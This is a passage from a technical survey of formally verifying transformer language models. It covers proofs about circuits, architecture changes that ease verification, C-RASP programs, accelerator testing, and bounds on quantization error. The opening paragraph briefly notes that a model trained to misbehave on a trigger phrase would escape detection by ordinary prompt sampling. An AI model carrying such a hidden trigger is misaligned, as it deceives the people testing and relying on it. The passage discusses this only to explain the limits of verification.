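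The bound also applies only to prompts drawn from the same source as the sample. People who try to make a model misbehave choose prompts that the source may almost never produce. If someone has trained a model to misbehave when a prompt contains one particular phrase, testing 10,000 ordinary prompts would almost certainly not reveal this.

### Proofs about a circuit

Besides limiting the prompts, a researcher can limit the proof to a circuit, a small set of connections within a model that is enough to perform one narrow task. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani verified such circuits in two models.

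The smaller model has about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. It learned to close a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark and to close a bracket with the right kind of bracket. Each task has only 128 possible inputs. Somani proved four properties for circuits of three and six connections:

- The circuit makes the same choice as a simple written rule.
- Changing irrelevant parts of the text doesn't change the choice.
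- Removing any one connection changes the choice for at least one input.
- The choice stays the same if every entry of the final vector moves by up to 0.01.

Running all 128 inputs would be enough for the first property. The last property covers infinitely many vectors, so it needs a mathematical argument. The argument is short when no normalization follows the final vector, because each token's score is then a weighted sum of the vector's entries. If u and v are the weights for the right and wrong tokens, and each entry moves by at most ε, the right token's lead shrinks by at most ε·Σ|u_i − v_i|. If the lead is 0.6 and the absolute differences between the weights add up to 40, the right token stays ahead as long as ε is below 0.015.

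At the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, the main difficulty was finding an exact circuit. Somani looked for small circuits that made no mistakes on one set of prompts, then tested them on new prompts. One bracket circuit made 9 mistakes on 256 new prompts, and a later one made 1. The final bracket circuit made none on 512, but it included all 144 attention heads. The final quotation circuit had 17 connections and made 1 mistake.

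Somani therefore built a circuit instead of looking for one. He replaced two attention heads with short programs that compute where to attend from the tokens and their positions. Retraining the whole model around the programs restored the right answers, but the model could also produce them without the programs, and removing both changed none of its choices. In the version he verified, he trained only the weights that carry information through the two heads and froze all other parameters.

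The resulting circuit has three connections and uses one of the two program heads. Somani proved all four properties for 1,280 prompts, half for each kind of quotation mark, in 66.61 seconds. The program's choice is fixed for a given prompt, so attention involves no product of unknowns. The calculation therefore reduces to arithmetic on exact fractions, and the solver doesn't need to search. By contrast, an earlier encoding that kept all the intermediate steps took about 494 seconds to build for a single prompt.

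The result is much narrower than a proof about GPT-2:

- **The model:** The proof covers a circuit in a rebuilt model. Before the rebuilding, the model chose the right mark for 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts even without the two heads, so other parts of it can do the same job.
- **The choice:** It compares only the two quotation marks. A third token could have a higher score than both.
- **The prompts:** It covers only the 1,280 listed prompts, and the solver found a counterexample outside the list.
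- **The arithmetic:** It uses exact fractions, whereas the model runs in floating point. The largest difference between the two in a token's score was about 0.00000001, which is very unlikely to change a choice, but the proof doesn't cover it.

Running the whole model on these prompts would give a stronger guarantee about its answers. The circuit proof adds a computer-checked explanation of one mechanism.

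### Models that are easier to verify

To make the circuit verifiable, Somani first changed the model's architecture by replacing softmax with sparsemax and GELU with LeakyReLU. Sparsemax is built from linear pieces, and LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant. A verifier can describe both functions with linear constraints and a choice between cases, without a table or an exponential.

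Somani removed normalization from a trained model. During 5,000 further training steps, he replaced each of the model's 25 normalization operations with multiplication by a constant, and then merged the constants into the neighboring weights. This eliminated the squares, square roots and divisions that normalization adds to a formula. He had also tried replacing normalization with BandNorm, which is built from linear pieces, but it was less accurate and harder to verify. For one small model with BandNorm, the verifier couldn't determine whether the model was robust on half the inputs, although it found no failures. For a model without normalization, it could determine this on every input.

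The losses reported in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* correspond to these perplexities on web text:

| Model | Perplexity | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 design | 22.97 | |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 24.46 | +6.5% |
| BandNorm only | 27.61 | +20.2% |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU, normalization removed | 24.67 | +7.4% |
| The same with two program heads | 25.57 | +11.3% |

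Sparsemax accounts for nearly all of the 6.5%, and LeakyReLU adds no measurable loss. Removing normalization worsens performance by less than 1%, which makes it the best trade-off in the table. On a second test text, the model without normalization was slightly better than the original, though this may reflect its extra training.

These drops in quality are similar in size to the 8.3% increase in perplexity that Solberg's integer arithmetic causes in Qwen2.5-32B, but nobody seems to have combined the two approaches. Removing normalization could make integers harder to use, since normalization keeps activations within a predictable range. Switching from SwiGLU to LeakyReLU might also degrade current models more.

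These changes make a formula smaller but do not remove its hardest part. In small circuits with five connections each, removing BandNorm cut the number of constraints per connection from about 113,000 to 66,000. Replacing attention with programs cut it to about 31,000 in a separately extracted circuit. In the 16-token formula for Qwen2.5-32B, normalization accounts for only about a seventh of the products of two unknowns. Sparsemax removes none of the products in the attention scores or the weighted values, so the lane-departure transformer described earlier still needed quadratic constraints.

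### Programs in place of transformers

A more radical redesign replaces the whole transformer with a program. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, verify programs in C-RASP, a small language that theorists use to describe what transformers can learn. Its programs read a text from left to right and count symbols. The following one recognizes balanced brackets:

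- Opens is the number of "[" so far.
- Closes is the number of "]" so far.
- There is a violation wherever Closes is greater than Opens.
- The program accepts the text if it has no violations and Opens equals Closes at the end.

For the text "[ ] ] [", both counts end at 2, but the third symbol causes a violation, so the program rejects the text.

Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for the software in embedded controllers. Existing tools can prove by induction that a condition in a Lustre program holds after every step, however long the input is. In the bracket program, for example, the number of violations never falls, so if it is above zero after one symbol, it is also above zero after the next. Therefore, no continuation can repair a text that already has a violation.

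With this translation, the tools can check whether two programs accept the same texts, whether one accepts only texts the other accepts, or whether a program accepts any text. Learning a program from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds for each benchmark. The general problem is undecidable, so the tools can't settle every case.

These proofs cover texts of any length, and no method provides such proofs for a trained language model. However, the C-RASP programs don't come from trained transformers. Jiang and colleagues search for a program that fits a set of example texts by making small random changes and mostly keeping those that help. This works for bracket matching and similar formal languages, but nobody knows how to write a useful chatbot this way. The counters in C-RASP are also unlimited integers, which a transformer with fixed-width numbers can't reproduce on very long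 texts.

### Chips and kernels that follow an integer specification

A proof about an integer function is useful only if the hardware computes that function. The tests in *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* show how much evidence of this testing can provide for an 8-bit chip whose specification allows only one result for every operation.

Shashank, the chip's designer, ran a translation model with 60 million parameters on a simulation of the circuit. Translating ten proverbs took 70,320 operations, and all 37.9 megabytes of output matched the software model's. A separate set of 34 test runs, many with random operations, also produced no mismatches. The tests covered every situation on the designer's list and executed about 95% of the code that describes the circuit.

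One bug shows why such tests are weaker than a proof. The unit that looks up token vectors reads its list of positions in groups of up to 64. An early version filled its queue with duplicates whenever it had to fetch a second group. Every test with 64 or fewer positions passed, and the bug was found only when a random test used more.

Exhaustive testing can prove a small unit correct. An 8-bit multiplier has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a computer can try them all. The requantization step turns a 32-bit sum into an 8-bit number, so it has 4.3 billion cases for each choice of constants. A simple program can check that many in seconds, as in Preiner's multiplication example. The softmax unit takes a whole row of numbers as input, which gives it far too many cases to test exhaustively. An exact specification makes a formal proof possible for softmax, but the TFA tests don't include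 one.

A chip can also match its specification without matching the original model. The chip's translations were identical to the floating-point model's for only five of the ten proverbs, although Shashank judged the other five equally valid.

Solberg's software attention kernel computes attention scores in floating point for speed, but the scores are provably exact. Each score is the sum of 128 products whose factors are integers no larger than 180, so it never exceeds 128 · 180² = 4,147,200. This is below 2^24, so no addition rounds for any prompt. The same argument applies to the MXFP4 sums of Rhyner and colleagues. Solberg relied on testing for the program as a whole, comparing its output token by token with that of a reference version.

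### Bounding the effect of quantization

Another approach is to prove how much a quantized network can differ from its original. In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) write each number in a network as a center plus multiples of unknown errors between −1 and 1. If x is 5 + e and y is 3 + e, with the same unknown e, the method finds that x − y is exactly 2, whereas separate ranges for x and y would allow anything from 0 to 4. Rounding and clipping together add one new error per neuron. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with six layers of 50 neurons, the more precise of the method's two versions took 0.4 seconds on average. Its bounds had an average width of 1.4 when each input could vary by about 1% of its range and 706 when each could vary by about 10%. An older method gave wider bounds in the first case (8.5) and narrower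 bounds in the second (435).

*Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) uses a bound to decide when a quantized classifier's answer is certain to match the original network's. For each class, it calculates a limit on how large a lead the quantized network can give that class when the original would choose a different one. Suppose the limit for "7" is 1.5. If the 8-bit network chooses "7" with a lead of 2.1, the original must also choose "7". If the lead is only 1.2, the system runs a 12-bit version, then a 16-bit version if needed, and finally the original. The answer therefore matches the original's for every possible input, and multiplication takes about a quarter as much computation on average. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, the 8-bit limit was enough to guarantee a match for only 14% of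 test images, but the 12-bit limit was enough for 91%. The analysis assumes real-valued sums, so it isn't bit-precise.

Neither method handles attention. Even with a perfect bound, a language model would often need the fallback, because the fallback must catch every disagreement. For Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the original model would have to run for at least one token in seven.
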